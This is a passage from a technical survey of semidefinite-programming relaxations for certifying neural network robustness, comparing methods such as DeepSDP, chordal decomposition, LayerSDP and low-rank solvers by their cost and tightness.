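*Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) reports that time grows with the sixth power of the number of activations and memory with the fourth, and estimates that a network with 10,000 activations would need about 10 petabytes. The memory estimate is consistent with an SDP that has one constraint for each distinct entry of $P$. Such an SDP would have 50 million constraints, and storing half of the symmetric matrix $M$ in double precision (8 bytes per number) would take 10 petabytes.

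The relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues has far fewer constraints, about four per neuron, with three for the ReLU and one for its bounds. Adding one for each input gives about 2,100 constraints for the network with 1,135 rows, and half of $M$ takes 18 megabytes. With one constraint per entry of $P$, half of $M$ would take 1.7 terabytes, which is hard to reconcile with a 25-minute solve on a four-core processor. For this relaxation, n⁴ time and n² memory are therefore the better guide. Even n⁴ may be too high, because it assumes the matrices $A_j$ are dense, and good solvers exploit their zeros. The sixth power applies when someone adds constraints for all pairs of neurons, or formulates the problem for the solver with every entry of $P$ as a separate unknown.

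### Storing the matrix, and solving again for each class

A dense $P$ with 10,000 rows has 100 million entries and takes 0.8 GB in double precision, regardless of the number of constraints. With 65,000 rows, about the number of neurons in ConvLarge, it takes 34 GB. An interior-point solver needs several matrices of this size at once, for the current solution, its dual, the next step and the factorizations. A single copy of $P$ would take about 180 exabytes for the 4.7 billion neuron values that GPT-3 computes on a 1,000-token text.

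*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have lowered the best known exponent of matrix multiplication to 9/4 in October 2026, from about 2.37 in 2024, and to have proved in November that no method can do better. The October result would slightly reduce the theoretical number of operations in dense matrix algebra, but a dense n × n matrix still has n² entries to store.

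Larger savings require avoiding the dense matrix. Xue and colleagues use chordal decomposition to split DeepSDP's main bottleneck, one large matrix constraint, into smaller constraints. First-order and low-rank solvers work without storing $P$ in full.

These figures are for a single SDP, which covers one input and one rival class, so a classifier with 1,000 classes needs up to 999 SDPs per image. Even at 25 minutes per image, the 1,000 images in the 2018 experiments would take 17 days of computing per network, and the full MNIST test set of 10,000 images would take almost half a year. A verifier can skip images that the network misclassifies and can stop on an image once the check fails for one rival class, but neither saves much time when the network is accurate and robust.

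### When one hidden layer is exact

The second problem, looseness, would remain if all this computing were free. Zhang's theorem about exactness concerns the smallest change to an input $\hat x$ that brings the output of a hidden layer within a distance ρ of a target $\hat z$. If the output is already that close, the answer is zero and the relaxation finds it. Otherwise the relaxation is exact if

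$$\rho < \frac{\hat z_{\min}}{2(1+\kappa)} \quad\text{and}\quad \|W\hat x - \hat z\|_\infty < \frac{\hat z_{\min}^2}{2\rho\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \|W\|^2\,\|(WW^\top)^{-1}\|_\infty,$$

where $\hat z_{\min}$ is the smallest entry of the target. The number κ equals 1 if the neurons' weight vectors are perpendicular and equally long, and grows as they become more alike. If κ is 1 and every entry of the target is 1, then ρ must be below 0.25. For ρ = 0.2, the value entering each neuron must also start within 2.5 of its target. The inverse in κ exists only if the layer has no more neurons than inputs, so this condition cannot apply to a layer that is wider than its input.

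The theorem also does not make the robustness margin exact for one hidden layer. Zhang shows that the usual attack problem corresponds to the limit in which ρ goes to infinity and the target moves away with it, where the relaxation is generally loose. In the two-neuron example, which had one hidden layer, the SDP bound was 2.41ε and the true maximum was 2ε.

### How a second layer breaks exactness

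Zhang explains the effect of depth with the network max(0, max(0, x)), which computes the same function as a single ReLU. If the starting input is −1 and the output must be within 0.4 of 1, the nearest suitable input is 0.6, at a distance of 1.6. The relaxation also gives 1.6 for a single ReLU, but only 1.43 for two.

The vector picture shows where the difference comes from. With one layer, the tip of the output vector $\vec z$ must lie in a ball of radius 0.4 around the tip of the axis vector $\vec e$. The best choice is the shortest vector in that ball, which points along the axis and has length 0.6. With two layers, only the second output has to lie in the ball. The first output then has more freedom, because the second ReLU can bring a tilted vector closer to the axis. If the first output has length $r$ and makes an angle θ with the axis, the problem becomes

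$$\min_{r,\,\theta}\ \ r + \cos\theta \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad r \ge \frac{0.84}{0.4 + \cos\theta}.$$

Along the axis, cos θ is 1 and $r$ is 0.6, so their sum is 1.6. Tilting the vector until cos θ is 0.52 lengthens it to 0.92 but lowers the sum to 1.43.

Zhang found the same pattern on a convolutional MNIST network, using 1,000 instances for each depth and range of targets. The relaxation of the first layer alone was exact in every instance for suitable values of ρ, but with two or more layers it was never exact. Exactness is a stricter test than verification, so an inexact relaxation can still certify many inputs.

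### Weak bounds on early layers

Bounds on the hidden neuron can correct the SDP's error in the two-ReLU example. Since the second ReLU leaves the first one's output unchanged, that output must lie between 0.6 and 1.4. Adding this range to the SDP restores the exact answer of 1.6. Adding the looser range from 0 to 1.4 gives only 1.44, hardly better than using no bounds.

In a real network, a faster method has to supply these ranges, and its errors accumulate. For the earlier neurons max(0, x₁ + x₂) and max(0, x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −ε and ε, interval arithmetic correctly limits each output to 2ε. If a neuron in the next layer adds the two outputs, interval arithmetic adds their separate limits to get 4ε, but the true limit is 2ε because the outputs cannot both be large at once.

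This error affects the SDP through the cap on vector lengths. When the new neuron's output is ε, the range from 0 to 4ε lets its vector be up to 2ε long, while the correct range would allow only 1.41ε. The SDP then lets a further ReLU that receives this value output up to 1.5ε instead of 1.21ε, although the true output is ε. Loose ranges can also make a stable neuron look unstable. With a bias of −3ε, the new neuron would always be inactive, but interval arithmetic would let its input reach +ε.

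Better ranges make a large difference. On the adversarially trained MNIST network from 2018, the SDP with ranges from interval arithmetic fell 9 points short of the PGD upper bound. Dathathri and colleagues took their ranges from CROWN, which propagates linear bounds, and verified 91.0% against an upper bound of 93.4%, a gap of 2.4 points, though on different test images. Their solver does not explain the smaller gap, since it gave slightly worse bounds than an interior-point method on matching problems.

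The gap between the share of images verified and the upper bound from PGD widened again for larger networks. On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, Dathathri and colleagues verified 39.6% of images for a network with about 10,000 activations, against an upper bound of 53.0%. For a network with about 20,000 activations, they verified 32.8% against an upper bound of 64.0%. The two networks were trained differently, and the solver ran for a limited number of steps, so size and a looser relaxation may not explain the whole increase.

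### Why extra constraints are no free repair

Adding a constraint that the real network satisfies keeps the SDP sound and may tighten the relaxation by ruling out some of the tilted vectors. One extra constraint per neuron adds little computation, but constraints on pairs of neurons, like those in DeepSDP, add much more. For 1,000 neurons with four constraints each, there are 4,000 constraints, and the full matrix $M$ takes 128 megabytes. Adding a constraint for each of the 499,500 pairs increases this to about 2 terabytes. Solving time then grows at close to the sixth power of the number of neurons.

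Extra constraints can also stop the solver from working at all. An interior-point method needs at least one positive definite matrix that satisfies every constraint. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* shows that this condition fails in deep networks, even very narrow ones. If a neuron's upper bound is zero, for example, its diagonal entry in $P$ must be zero, so $P$ can't be positive definite. Removing all neurons that could be identified as inactive did not solve the problem. In tests on MNIST images shrunk to 5 by 5 pixels, with 20 neurons per layer, the smallest eigenvalue of $P$ could be at most about 2 × 10⁻⁵ on average for two layers and 4 × 10⁻⁹ for eight. From ten layers on, this maximum was indistinguishable from zero.

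They then tried a standard solver on full-size images. With the 2018 relaxation, it solved 98% of the problems at eight layers, 14% at ten and none at twelve. The twelve-layer networks have only 240 hidden neurons, so size alone cannot explain the failures. When they removed the bounds on hidden neurons, the solver solved every problem at twelve layers and 66% at sixteen.

*Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* also reports that removing the bounds on hidden neurons barely loosened the result, and concludes that these bounds do more harm than good. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 experiments, in which the SDP failed on more than 90% of images without them. But the paper measured the loss only on problems that every method could solve, which excludes the deepest networks, and it compared the values of the resulting bounds rather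 than the number of images verified. The 2018 networks were also much wider, with up to 500 neurons in a layer. Bounds on hidden neurons still look necessary for wide, shallow networks, but in deep, narrow ones they can prevent an interior-point solver from reaching any answer.

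## How much does exploiting sparsity save, and what limits remain?

DeepSDP combines all of its constraints into one large matrix. The entry in row i and column j can be nonzero only if some constraint multiplies value i by value j. The ReLU equation z(z − w·x − b) = 0 multiplies a neuron's output by itself, by the outputs of the previous layer and by a constant, but never multiplies a value in layer 2 by a value in layer 5, for example. For a network with 4 inputs and 12 hidden layers of 40 neurons, the matrix has 485 rows, and about three quarters of its entries are always zero.

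A solver gains nothing from the matrix's zeros if it treats the matrix as one dense block. Chordal decomposition replaces the block with several smaller ones, each covering a group of variables that occur together.

### Splitting one matrix into several

Draw a graph with one node for each row of the matrix and an edge wherever an entry may be nonzero. The graph is chordal if every loop of four or more nodes has a shortcut, meaning an edge between two nodes that are not neighbors on the loop. A clique is a group of nodes with an edge between every two of them. According to the chordal decomposition theorem, which Zheng and colleagues trace to papers from the 1980s, a matrix $Z$ with a chordal pattern is PSD exactly when

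$$Z = \sum_k E_k^\top Z_k E_k \qquad \text{with every } Z_k \succeq 0.$$

There is one small matrix $Z_k$ for each largest clique, and $E_k$ puts its entries into the right rows and columns of the large matrix. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, rows 1 and 3 have no direct link, so the cliques are {1, 2} and {2, 3}:

$$\begin{bmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 2 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 2 \end{bmatrix}.$$

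Ordinary elimination produces this split. The first piece is the first column, (2, 1, 0), multiplied by its own transpose and divided by 2. Subtracting this piece from the matrix leaves the second, which involves only rows 2 and 3. The nodes of a chordal graph can always be ordered so that elimination never turns a zero entry into a nonzero one.

Without a chordal pattern, the split can fail. Take four nodes in a loop with no shortcut:

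$$\begin{bmatrix} 1.5 & 1 & 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 1.5 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1.5 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 & 1.5 \end{bmatrix}.$$

This matrix is PSD, with a smallest eigenvalue of about 0.09. Its cliques are the four edges, so each piece would be a 2 × 2 matrix with 1 or −1 off the diagonal. Such a piece is PSD only if its two diagonal entries add up to at least 2. The diagonal entries of the four pieces would therefore have to add up to at least 8, but those of the matrix add up to only 6.

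If the graph is not chordal, adding edges can always make it so. This means treating some zeros as if they could be nonzero, and it makes the cliques larger. Finding the extension with the fewest new edges is NP-complete in general, but for a neural network, the order of the layers suggests a good extension.

### Chordal-DeepSDP

In *Exploiting Sparsity for Neural Network Verification*, Newton and Papachristodoulou (2021) applied this idea to DeepSDP. They found that a fully connected network gives a block-arrow pattern, with overlapping blocks along the diagonal for neighboring layers and a border for the constant. Splitting the matrix made the solver significantly faster without making the bounds less accurate. But Xue and colleagues object that this version accepts only specifications about the output, and that its chordal structure was conjectured but not proved.

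Their own version, Chordal-DeepSDP, also accepts specifications that relate the output to the input, such as a limit on the output's length as a multiple of the input's. These specifications link the input to the last hidden layer, creating a loop from the input through all the hidden layers and back. In a deep network, this loop has no shortcut, so the pattern is not chordal. Xue and colleagues make it chordal by adding edges from the last hidden layer to every other layer. Each largest clique then consists of two adjacent layers, the last hidden layer and the constant.

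Chordal-DeepSDP gives the same best bounds as DeepSDP. DeepSDP's matrix also fits the enlarged pattern, which only adds positions where entries may be nonzero. Because the enlarged pattern is chordal, the theorem applies, so a set of multipliers works for DeepSDP exactly when it works for Chordal-DeepSDP.

Constraints that relate one layer to the next, such as bounds on hidden neurons, preserve the sparsity pattern. DeepSDP's pair constraints often break it, because a constraint on one neuron in layer 2 and another in layer 5, for example, links those layers directly. *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification* (Newton and Papachristodoulou, 2022) leaves out pair constraints partly for this reason. Pairs within a single layer would fit into the cliques, but only pairs across layers had improved DeepSDP's bounds. The decomposition is therefore exact for the constraints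 it can include, but it excludes some of the most useful ones.

### A further split that may not be exact

The edges added to make the pattern chordal stand for entries that are really zero. Chordal-DeepSDP-2 uses this to split the cliques again. Within a clique, it forbids entries between the two adjacent layers and the last hidden layer. The clique then falls apart into one block for the two layers and the constant, and another for the last hidden layer and the constant. (The published formula does this to the final clique too, where it would delete a real connection between the last two hidden layers. That clique has to stay whole.)

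Any proof found this way is also a valid DeepSDP proof. Xue and colleagues conjecture the converse, because they saw no loss of accuracy in their experiments. But in their speed tests they bounded one output coordinate at a time, with no link between output and input. Without that link there is no loop, so the theorem already guarantees an exact split into adjacent layers. The conjecture matters for specifications that link output and input, where a long loop remains. The 4 × 4 example shows that a loop can make an exact split impossible, but whether this happens for matrices that come from networks is an open question.

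### Why depth helps and width does not

Solving time grows at least as fast as the cube of a block's size, so adding up the cubes of the block sizes gives a rough idea of the saving. The table shows this sum for the network with twelve hidden layers of 40 neurons, and for the same network with one of the middle layers widened to 4,096.

| Formulation | Blocks, all layers 40 wide | Sum of cubes | Largest blocks, one layer 4,096 wide | Sum of cubes |
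|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSDP | one of 485 | 114 million | one of 4,541 | 94 billion |
| Chordal-DeepSDP | ten of 121, one of 85 | 18 million | two of 4,177 | 146 billion |
| Chordal-DeepSDP-2 | mostly 81 | 8 million | two of 4,137 | 142 billion |

For the narrow network, Chordal-DeepSDP reduces the estimated computation by a factor of 6, and Chordal-DeepSDP-2 by a factor of about 15. Adding more layers of the same width would increase both factors, because it adds blocks without enlarging them. With one wide layer, however, the split versions need about 1.5 times as much computation as plain DeepSDP, because two cliques contain that layer and each is nearly as large as the original matrix.

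If all twelve layers were 4,096 wide, the factors of 6 and 15 would apply again, but the cliques would have 12,289 rows. Most general-purpose solvers handle only a few hundred rows. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not decompose wide layers.

### The cart-pole experiments

Their test problem, predicting the motion of a cart with a pole hinged on top (a cart-pole), lends itself to deep networks. Four numbers describe the cart-pole's state: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rate of turning. Xue and colleagues trained networks to predict these numbers 0.05 seconds ahead. Feeding a network's output back into it predicts further ahead, and is equivalent to using a deeper network with the same layer widths. Applying a network of four 40-neuron layers three times gives the twelve-layer example above.

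On a server with 692 GB of memory, plain DeepSDP sometimes ran out of memory on these three steps. With a network of 10-neuron layers, it managed seven steps but often ran out of memory at eight. Both chordal versions were much faster and handled more steps. Chordal-DeepSDP-2 was tested on up to 30 steps with the network of 40-neuron layers, which amounts to 120 hidden layers and 4,800 neurons.

A preprocessing step that isn't specific to neural networks was just as important. The software package Dualization.jl rewrites an SDP as its dual before passing it to the solver, which often made plain DeepSDP more than ten times faster. With this step, DeepSDP was more than three times faster than Chordal-DeepSDP in nearly all the deeper tests. It was also faster than Chordal-DeepSDP-2 on sufficiently shallow networks, but Chordal-DeepSDP-2 remained faster on deeper ones.

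Xue and colleagues found this surprising, because their solver works on the primal and dual problems together. They suspect that the rewritten problem suits the solver's internal heuristics. The number of equations may be a simpler explanation. If the modeling software introduces a separate unknown for each distinct entry of a matrix with 485 rows, the solver has to satisfy 117,855 equations, and the matrix $M$ for its Newton step takes 111 GB if dense. The dual form has about one equation per multiplier, or some 2,000, and $M$ takes about 32 MB. Whichever explanation is right, the comparison with unprocessed DeepSDP exaggerates how much chordal sparsity helps.

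### One matrix for each pair of layers

The same idea applies to the matrix $P$ of the 2018 relaxation, which holds products of neuron values. Products of values from distant layers appear in no linear constraint, so their entries can take any values that make $P$ positive semidefinite. If the sparsity pattern is chordal, a counterpart of the decomposition theorem shows that such values exist exactly when the block for each clique is positive semidefinite.

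In *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Layer-based Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Cuts*, Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues use this to replace $P$ with one smaller matrix for each pair of adjacent layers. Neighboring matrices share a layer, and their entries for that layer must be equal. This takes 861 equations for a layer of 40 neurons and 8.4 million for a layer of 4,096. Storing half of a dense $M$ for 8.4 million equations would take about 280 terabytes. Merging several layers into one clique removes some of these equations but makes the matrices larger.

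Batten and colleagues also add the upper edge of the triangle relaxation as a linear constraint. The original SDP can be loose even for a stable neuron. If a neuron's input lies between 0 and 1, its output equals its input, but at an input of 0.25 the SDP allows an output of up to 0.375. The added constraint removes this error, so the combined relaxation is always at least as tight as both the SDP and the triangle. The original SDP's looseness matters in practice. On a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, the original SDP took longer than the linear relaxation and verified fewer images at some radii.

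The full method, LayerSDP, verified far more images than the linear relaxation on most of the test networks. The table shows verified accuracy on the first 100 MNIST test images and the solver's time per image. The first network is the adversarially trained one from 2018.

| Hidden layers | PGD upper bound | LayerSDP | LayerSDP without most overlap equations | Linear relaxation | Time for the 2018 SDP |
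|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200, 100, 50 | 94% | 91% (160 s) | 72% (81 s) | 65% | 3,974 s |
| 5 of 100 | 91% | 75% (545 s) | 24% (31 s) | 21% | 2,456 s |
| 8 of 100 | 86% | 35% (470 s) | 18% (39 s) | 18% | 2,386 s |
| 5 of 200 | 96% | 92% (2,133 s) | 33% (89 s) | 30% | 16,030 s |
| 8 of 200 | 91% | 42% (1,874 s) | 27% (131 s) | 27% | 19,698 s |

The faster variant requires neighboring matrices to agree on the values in the shared layer but not on the products of those values. On the deeper networks, this variant verifies hardly more than the linear relaxation. Much of the SDP's advantage therefore depends on the overlap equations for the products, whose number grows with the square of the width.

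At the same perturbation radius, LayerSDP's verified accuracy falls from 92% on a network with five hidden layers of 200 neurons to 42% on one with eight, while the PGD upper bound falls only from 96% to 91%. Decomposition gives the same optimum as the large SDP, so it cannot tighten a relaxation that becomes looser with depth.

The time savings in this table range from about 4.5 to 25 times. Sparsity accounts for only part of this, since Batten and colleagues also pruned inactive neurons and wrote their own conversion of the problem for the solver. For the network with two layers of 64 neurons, they attribute a saving of two orders of magnitude to pruning and decomposition together. Splitting by layers can explain little of that saving, because with 784 inputs it reduces the largest block only from 913 rows to 849, although Zheng and colleagues credit the result to sparsity alone.

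### Products of bounds as extra constraints

Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio, in *Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations*, tighten the layer-wise SDP by multiplying known inequalities together. If two values x and y both lie between 0 and 1, then (1 − x)(1 − y) cannot be negative, so xy is at least x + y − 1. In the SDP, this becomes a linear constraint on the matrix entry for xy. When the entries for x and y are both 0.8, the PSD condition and the bounds on each value allow the xy entry to be as low as 0.48. The product constraint raises that minimum to 0.6.

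These constraints fit into the cliques because they involve only adjacent layers, but there are up to three for every pair of neurons in neighboring layers. Two layers of 100 neurons can have up to 30,000 of them, and two layers of 1,024 can have up to 3.1 million. Lan and colleagues therefore add only some of them, starting with the pairs that have the largest weights. In tests on small random networks, adding the first 20% produced most of the improvement.

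The gain on trained networks is large. For eight hidden layers of 100 neurons, verified accuracy doubled from 35% to 70%, while the time per image rose from 7,119 to 10,800 seconds. Lan and colleagues left out the conversion steps that had made LayerSDP fast in the earlier experiments, and here it was only 1.7 times as fast as the undecomposed SDP on the same network.

The method also verified two networks with seven hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, which seem to exceed the width limit. Both were trained using interval bounds, which tends to leave many neurons inactive, and the method removes inactive neurons before building the SDP. It verified 82% of images at a radius of 0.1, taking about 98 minutes per image, and 26% at a radius of 0.3.

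On these wide networks, the SDP verified a few percentage points more than interval arithmetic, which takes almost no time and verified 80% at a radius of 0.1 and 22% at 0.3. The abstract instead presents the SDP's 82% as an improvement on the 0% verified by a linear relaxation. That 0% is hard to explain, because a triangle relaxation built on interval bounds can't be looser than interval arithmetic.

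Lan and colleagues conclude that SDP relaxations remain too coarse for deep and large networks. *A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification*, a later paper by Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio, adds constraints based on eigenvectors and splits the problem into cases. This can provably close the remaining gap, but splitting brings back the risk of exponentially many cases.

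### Proofs of higher degree

DeepSDP multiplies each constraint by a number. Sparse polynomial optimization also allows multiplication by polynomials, which can produce proofs that numbers alone cannot. To show that an output $y$ never exceeds γ, one looks for an identity of the form

$$\gamma - y = s_0 + \sum_i s_i\, g_i + \sum_j t_j\, h_j,$$

where every $g_i$ is at least zero for the real network and every $h_j$ equals zero. The polynomials $s_0$ and $s_i$ have to be sums of squares, so they are never negative, while the $t_j$ can be any polynomials. The right-hand side is then never negative, which proves the bound. An SDP can search for sums of squares, because a polynomial is one exactly when a PSD matrix represents it. Higher degrees never give worse bounds.

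Newton and Papachristodoulou combine this with the cliques of adjacent layers. With multipliers of the lowest degree, their method is as accurate as DeepSDP and scales better with depth. With second-degree multipliers, it produced nearly optimal bounds for a ReLU network with eight layers of eight neurons, while DeepSDP's bounds were clearly looser.

But higher-degree relaxations are even more sensitive to width. For two layers of 40 neurons, a second-order relaxation can involve all 3,321 products of up to two variables, so a block with 81 rows can grow to 3,321 rows, though further sparsity within the polynomials can reduce this number. Even with such reductions, second-degree multipliers scaled poorly for ReLU networks with only eight neurons per layer. The networks in these tests also had random weights and at most two inputs. The largest accuracy test used a sigmoid network with ten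 layers of 50 neurons, but it was less demanding than that size suggests because the network's output was almost constant.

### When a sparse relaxation is exact

*Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2026) proves that a second-order relaxation made of small separate blocks can give the exact answer for certain networks with one hidden layer. The theorem requires that each unstable neuron share inputs with at most one other unstable neuron. The problem then separates into single neurons and pairs, and each pair gets its own block.

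For a pair, the shared inputs must affect both neurons through a single combined number. Each neuron's private inputs must also be able to switch it on or off whatever that number is. The following pair meets both conditions if a, b and s lie between −1 and 1:

$$z_1 = \max(0,\; 2a + s), \qquad z_2 = \max(0,\; 2b + s).$$

The neurons max(0, x₁ + x₂) and max(0, x₁ − x₂) do not meet the theorem's condition, because they combine the same two inputs differently and neither has an input that the other lacks. The theorem also places a condition on the objective.

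In an ordinary fully connected layer, every neuron uses every input, so the sharing condition fails as soon as three neurons are unstable. The theorem goes beyond an earlier result by Azuma and colleagues for neurons that share no inputs, but it does not yet cover the layers that people usually want to verify.

### Convolutions and skip connections

A neuron in a convolutional layer uses only a small patch of the previous layer, so the block for two adjacent layers also contains many zeros. Batten and colleagues expect chordal decomposition to benefit from this but leave it to future work. The gain would be limited because the patches overlap and form a grid full of loops.

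In a network of six convolutional layers, each with 32 × 32 positions, 16 channels and 3 × 3 patches, cliques of two whole layers would have 32,769 rows. Each clique could instead cover two neighboring rows of positions in all six layers, sweeping across the image. For ReLU constraints, this would reduce the cliques to 6,145 rows, which is still far more than a standard solver can handle. Any fully connected layer after the convolutions would add its neurons to every clique, since it uses all positions.

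Skip connections reduce the savings from decomposition. If a layer receives the output of the layer two places back as well as the previous one, its ReLU equations link three layers, and the cliques have to contain all three. For layers of 40 neurons, the blocks grow from 81 to 121 rows, and the computation, which scales with the cube of block size, grows by a factor of 3.3. A connection from an early layer to a much later one creates a long loop, like the one between input and output in Chordal-DeepSDP. The simplest fix is again to include one end of the connection in every clique along the way, so each additional long connection can enlarge every block it passes.

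## Can better solvers and formulations make the full relaxation affordable?

Splitting the matrix by layers saves little when the layers are wide, because every block still covers two whole layers. A solver can instead avoid storing the matrix $P$. In 2020, Dathathri and colleagues did this by working only on the dual problem, whose unknowns are a few multipliers per neuron.

### Any multipliers can give a bound

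The one-neuron network from the triangle example shows how the dual works. The correct class leads by $1.5 + x_1 - z$, where $z = \max(0, x_1 + x_2)$ and both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The lead stays positive if $z - x_1$ stays below 1.5. As in a DeepSDP proof, one can add multiples of the constraints, so for any $a \ge 0$ and any $t$, every allowed input satisfies

$$z - x_1 \;\le\; z - x_1 + a(1 - x_1^2) + a(1 - x_2^2) + t\,z(x_1 + x_2 - z).$$

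The right-hand side is a quadratic function, and its maximum over all real numbers is a safe bound. The best multipliers, a ≈ 0.354 and t ≈ 0.707, give a maximum of √2, which corresponds to the SDP's bound of 0.086 on the lead. The rougher values a = 0.36 and t = 0.7 give a bound of 0.076, which proves robustness just as well. A solver can therefore stop as soon as its bound on the lead is positive.

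Some multipliers give a bound only after a correction. With a = 0.35 and t = 0.71, for example, the quadratic function grows without limit in one direction. Since $z$ is at most 2, $x_1^2 + x_2^2 + z^2$ is at most 6. Subtracting 0.005 times this sum gives the function a finite maximum, and adding 0.005 × 6 = 0.03 to that maximum keeps the bound valid. The lead is then at least 0.066.

Dathathri and colleagues use the same repair for whole networks. They rescale all inputs and neuron outputs to lie between −1 and 1 and list them, together with the number 1, in a vector $v$. Multipliers μ turn the verification problem into maximizing $c(\mu) + \tfrac12 v^\top M(\mu) v$. For any nonnegative μ and κ, the rival class leads the correct one by at most

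$$c(\mu) + \tfrac12 \sum_i (\kappa_i + s), \qquad s = \max\big(0,\, -\mathrm{eig}_{\min}(\mathrm{diag}(\kappa) - M(\mu))\big).$$

The $\kappa_i$ are multipliers for the limits $v_i^2 \le 1$. If the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(\kappa) - M(\mu)$ has a negative eigenvalue, adding $s$ to every $\kappa_i$ removes it. The lowest value of this bound equals the optimum of the 2018 SDP. The solver searches for this value by repeatedly taking a gradient step and resetting any negative multipliers to zero.

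### Passes through the network in place of a matrix

Each step needs the smallest eigenvalue of $M(\mu)$, a matrix with as many rows as there are values in the network. The Lanczos algorithm estimates it using only matrix-vector products. Since $M(\mu)$ consists of derivatives of an expression built from the network's layers, software for training neural networks can compute each product with a few forward and backward passes, without storing the matrix. For 10,000 neurons, the vectors from 200 Lanczos iterations take 16 MB, compared with 0.8 GB for the dense matrix.

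Lanczos tends to overestimate the smallest eigenvalue, which makes the bound look better than it is. Dathathri and colleagues therefore computed every final bound with an exact eigendecomposition. On one of their convolutional networks, this took 5 minutes, compared with 0.1 seconds for Lanczos. The exact method also needs the dense matrix, so memory grows linearly during the search but not in the final check. If the time grows with the cube of the size, the final check would take almost a day for ConvLarge, which has 65,000 neurons. For such networks, they suggest using high-confidence error bounds for Lanczos, but the certificate would then hold only with high probability.

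### What the first-order solver achieved

Compared with a linear relaxation, their solver raised verified accuracy from under 1% to 88% on an MNIST network and from 6% to 40% on a CIFAR-10 network. The table shows these results and some harder cases, all for convolutional networks with three hidden layers.

| Data and radius | Neurons | Training radius | PGD upper bound | First-order SDP | Linear relaxation |
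|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | about 10,000 | 0.1 | 95.2% | 87.8% | 0.4% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | about 10,000 | 0.3 | 80.0% | 43.4% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | about 10,000 | 2.2/255 | 53.0% | 39.6% | 5.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | about 10,000 | 4.4/255 | 55.6% | 47.8% | 26.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | about 20,000 | 2.2/255 | 64.0% | 32.8% | 2.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | about 20,000 | 4.4/255 | 62.0% | 46.0% | 20.4% |

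The smaller networks have about 200,000 parameters and the larger ones about 2 million. Adversarial training at twice the radius made both CIFAR-10 networks easier to verify, but their accuracy on unaltered images fell by 6 to 8 points. On a single P100 GPU, each problem took up to 15 minutes for small fully connected networks and up to 3 hours for convolutional ones.

The method also works for specifications that linear methods cannot express directly. Dathathri and colleagues verified the decoder of a variational autoencoder, a network that reconstructs an image from a short code. The specification limits the squared error of the reconstruction when the code changes slightly. The method verified this limit for changes about 50 times as large as interval arithmetic could handle.

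On ten MNIST problems small enough for an interior-point method, the SDP's optimum was on average 0.80 away from the margin that PGD found, and the first-order solver added only 0.10 to that gap. Other researchers reported worse results with this solver. For the adversarially trained network from 2018, Dathathri and colleagues report 91% verified accuracy, but a comparison by Lan and colleagues lists 84%. For the network trained with a gradient bound, the figures are 85% and 64%. On a network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons, the first-order solver verified no images, while an interior-point method verified 52% with the 2018 SDP.

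The cause may be slow convergence, since the relaxation should have the same optimum if the neuron bounds are the same. Dathathri and colleagues had to cut the step size for some multipliers tenfold because the bound was so sensitive to them. Lan and colleagues also estimate a running time of 5 to 6 hours per image on the three small networks from 2018, based on three images for each network.

### Storing a thin factor

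*Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (Chiu and Zhang, 2022) keeps the original problem but writes $P$ as $UU^\top$, where $U$ has only $r$ columns. This Burer–Monteiro factorization makes $P$ PSD for any $U$. For an MNIST network with 200 hidden neurons, $P$ has about 485,000 distinct entries, while a $U$ with ten columns has 9,850.

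In the vector picture, $r$ is the number of dimensions available to the vectors. With one dimension, they are ordinary numbers and the problem is exact. The two-neuron example needed a second dimension to reach its SDP bound of 2.41ε. Each extra dimension can only loosen the bound, until it equals the full SDP bound, so the low-rank problem is at least as tight as the SDP.

But the problem is no longer convex, so a solver may stop at a local optimum, which is better only than the points near it. With $r = 1$, the solver performs an adversarial attack. With more columns, it still finds only upper bounds on the minimum, which prove nothing about the network's safety.

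The proof has to come from the dual, which is the same for every $r$. Nonlinear solvers return multipliers along with their solution. Chiu and Zhang set any negative multipliers that should be nonnegative to zero, build the dual's matrix $S$ from them, and obtain

$$\text{margin} \;\ge\; d + R^2 \min\big(0,\, \mathrm{eig}_{\min}(S)\big).$$

Here $d$ is the dual objective, and $R^2$ is larger than the squared length of any vector $v$ the network can produce. If the smallest eigenvalue is clearly negative, its eigenvector gives a direction that improves the solution. The solver adds a column to $U$, moves in that direction and continues from there.

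In Chiu and Zhang's experiments, ten columns or fewer brought the certified bound to within about 10⁻⁸ of the value the solver found. Guaranteeing success can require a number of columns that grows like the square root of the number of neurons. The guarantee also assumes that no neuron's input lies exactly at the kink of the ReLU. If that assumption fails, the method may miss a proof, but it cannot produce a false one.

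The table shows how many of 1,000 correctly classified images each method certified, and the average time per image on a laptop. All networks have two hidden layers of 100 neurons. α,β-CROWN is a verifier that combines bound propagation with branch and bound, and here it had a 300-second limit.

| Training | ℓ2 radius | PGD upper bound | Low-rank SDP with neuron bounds | Low-rank SDP without them | α,β-CROWN | Best linear relaxation |
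|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 1.0 | 774 | 762 (47 s) | 757 (28 s) | 672 (24 s) | 209 (8 s) |
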